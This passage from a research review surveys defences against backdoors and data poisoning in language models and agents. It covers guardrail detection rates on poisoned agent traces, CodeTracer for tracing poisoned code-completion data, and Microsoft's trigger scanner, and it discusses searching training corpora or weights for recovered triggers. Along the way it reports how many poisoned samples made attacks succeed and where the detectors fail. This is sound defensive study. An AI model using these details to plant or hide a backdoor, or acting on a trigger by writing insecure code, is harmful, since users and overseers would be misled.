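| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.46% / 9.32% | 7.8% / 51.8% | 6.6% / 6.0% | 20.8% / 50.3% |

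None of the guardrails caught more than 7.8% of the directly supplied poison. GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged clean samples more often than poisoned ones in both direct tests. On τ-Bench, it flagged addresses and credit card numbers, which are normal in customer-service tasks. Boisvert and colleagues argue that guardrails miss the attack because they judge inputs and outputs in isolation, but the context determines whether an action is malicious.

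The best result is AprielGuard's 69.3% detection rate on indirectly poisoned web data, which would still leave about 380 of the 1,242 poisoned samples undetected. In the direct web test, the attack worked occasionally with 225 poisoned samples and 99.1% of the time with 454. On τ-Bench, the highest detection rate on indirectly poisoned data would leave 158 of 200 poisoned samples undetected. In the direct τ-Bench test, 40 poisoned samples had no effect, but with 100 the attack succeeded 97.1% of the time.

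These guardrails were general-purpose and had not been trained to find backdoors. A judge that was given information on which actions each task required, or that could compare many traces, might do better.

Three epochs of reinforcement learning on clean τ-Bench tasks did not remove the backdoor either, and the attack still succeeded 99.6% of the time. Boisvert and colleagues also tested a detector based on changes in the model's weights. It caught every attack but also flagged 97% of clean τ-Bench tasks and all clean WebArena samples, because the data used to set its threshold didn't match the real tasks.

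### Tracing poisoned code after an attack

Code-completion models suggest the next lines of a program, so a backdoor can make them suggest code with a security flaw. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) reports that static analysis, which checks code for known flaws without running it, failed to find disguised poison. Using a language model as a detector and clustering the code model's features were also ineffective.

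Their alternative, CodeTracer, begins with a harmful completion that a user has already reported. It then searches the fine-tuning data in three stages:

1. A language model reads the prompt and completion and writes a structured description of the flaw, called a fingerprint. The fingerprint describes what the code does, so changing variable names should not hide the match.
2. CodeTracer divides each training file into functions or short sections and compares them with the harmful code using a pre-trained encoder. It keeps the 500 files that contain the closest matches.
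3. A language model compares each of those files with the fingerprint and flags it if the code has the same unsafe behaviour.

If $\hat c$ is the harmful code, $d_1,\dots,d_n$ are the sections of file $d$ and $f$ is the encoder, the score in the second stage is

$$S(\hat c,d)=\max_{1\le i\le n}\cos\big(f(\hat c),f(d_i)\big).$$

Taking the highest score prevents a large amount of ordinary code from hiding one harmful function. The researchers tested eight attacks and three kinds of security flaw on a dataset of 80,000 clean files and usually 20 poisoned ones. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files, while ten other tracing methods missed between 17% and 100%. After the researchers removed the files it flagged, the attacks succeeded at most 3% of the time.

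In one test, CodeTracer wrongly flagged 40 clean files. The paper rounds this false-positive rate to 0.00, but there were only 20 poisoned files, so at most a third of the flags were correct. The second stage also guarantees a low false-positive rate because only 500 files reach the final judge, so CodeTracer can never flag more than about 0.6% of the dataset. A person could easily review the flagged files, which would also help if someone submitted a false report.

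CodeTracer can't be used for most pre-deployment screening because it needs an example of the harmful behaviour, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger usually can't produce. It would be useful before release only if testing happened to reveal a harmful completion, or if an earlier model trained on the same data had already caused an incident. Searching for every known type of insecure code would be a different task from detecting poisoning, since honest programmers also write insecure code.

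### Microsoft's trigger scanner

In February 2026, Microsoft researchers published a scanner that looks for backdoors in a finished language model. It needs no training data, known trigger or example of harmful behaviour. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes these backdoors from malware hidden in model files, which existing security software can look for.

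Trying every possible trigger is impractical. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are over $10^{22}$ possible five-token phrases. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, narrow the search by exploiting the fact that poisoned models often memorise their poisoned training examples. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message. It generates 510 outputs with different settings, hoping that some repeat training data.
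2. It groups outputs that share short strings of characters, joins overlapping strings and keeps the recurring fragments from the largest group.
3. It divides those fragments into sequences of two, five or ten tokens and tests each as a possible trigger on a few ordinary prompts.
4. It keeps the ten best candidates and tests whether any of them greatly changes the model's responses to other prompts.

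The third step combines three measurements into one loss. For a candidate trigger $x$ and a set of prompts $P$,

$$L(x)=\frac1{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\left[\gamma L_{\mathrm{attn}}(x,p)+\delta L_{\mathrm{ent}}(x,p)+\zeta L_{\mathrm{div}}(x,p)\right].$$

$L_{\mathrm{attn}}$ is low when the model gives the trigger little attention while processing the other tokens in the prompt. Attention measures how much the model uses one token when processing another, and backdoored models often process the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. $L_{\mathrm{ent}}$ is low when the trigger makes the output predictable, and $L_{\mathrm{div}}$ is low when it makes the model's usual response unlikely. The constants $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set the weight of each measurement.

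Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models that repeated a fixed sentence after the trigger. It also found working triggers in five of the six models that wrote insecure code. It produced no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner with a 20% false positive rate would also clear all 13 about 5% of the time.

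In its last step, the scanner needs a test that recognises a harmful change. The researchers measured similarity between responses to detect the fixed sentence and used a code analyser to detect security flaws, but a different behaviour might need another test. They also focused on fixed trigger phrases, while an attacker could use a topic or writing style as the trigger.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested one part of this approach on a model whose backdoor responded to expressions of obsession with a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 freely generated outputs was related to the backdoor, and that output would not have activated it. The experiment didn't run the full scanner or use its 510 settings, but it suggests that models may not often leak triggers that are based on meaning. *ToxScreen* (2026) provides about 800 backdoored models,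 with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, for testing methods for recovering triggers.

### Searching the corpus for a recovered trigger

A developer who has both the model and its training data could search that data for triggers the scanner recovers. One experiment by Bullwinkel and colleagues suggests that this could work, though they didn't test it as a way to clean a dataset. They compared the outputs leaked by 12 poisoned models with the fine-tuning examples used to plant the backdoor. Among the close matches, the most frequent examples all contained the trigger.

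An exact search would work best for a rare trigger. Suppose a phrase appears in all 250 poisoned documents and in 1,000 clean ones. Searching for it would return 1,250 documents, of which 20% would be poisoned, compared with 0.25% in the earlier example. A person could read them all in about 21 hours at one minute each. But one of the triggers in Microsoft's tests was "Current year: 2024", which also appears in ordinary text. Searching for that phrase alone could return too many clean documents, so the defender would also need to look for a shared source or similar text after the phrase.

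The recovered trigger may also be incomplete. Part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor, but a short fragment can match many more clean documents than the full trigger would. In one of the insecure-code tests, the scanner found a phrase that activated the backdoor but didn't resemble the real trigger. Searching the corpus for that phrase would probably miss the poisoned samples, though comparing the leaked text with training examples might still find them.

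The model's weights may provide another set of candidates. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) ranks all 49,152 tokens in a model's vocabulary by signs that fine-tuning has changed their effect. In 12 tests where the attacker tried to hide those signs deeper in the network, an improved version of the method ranked a trigger token first every time, while the original did so in eight. Searching the training data for one token could return many clean documents, so a defender would probably need to recover several tokens from the trigger phrase.

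For pretraining data, the search also comes after pretraining, the most expensive step. If it finds poison, the developer still has to retrain the model or try to remove the backdoor. Scanning a small trial model first could reduce the cost, but the Microsoft researchers tested only backdoors learned in fine-tuning. Their method prompts the model with a marker from the chat format, which tends to make it leak fine-tuning examples. The same marker may not make a model leak poisoned web pages, so a scanner for pretraining data may need different prompts.
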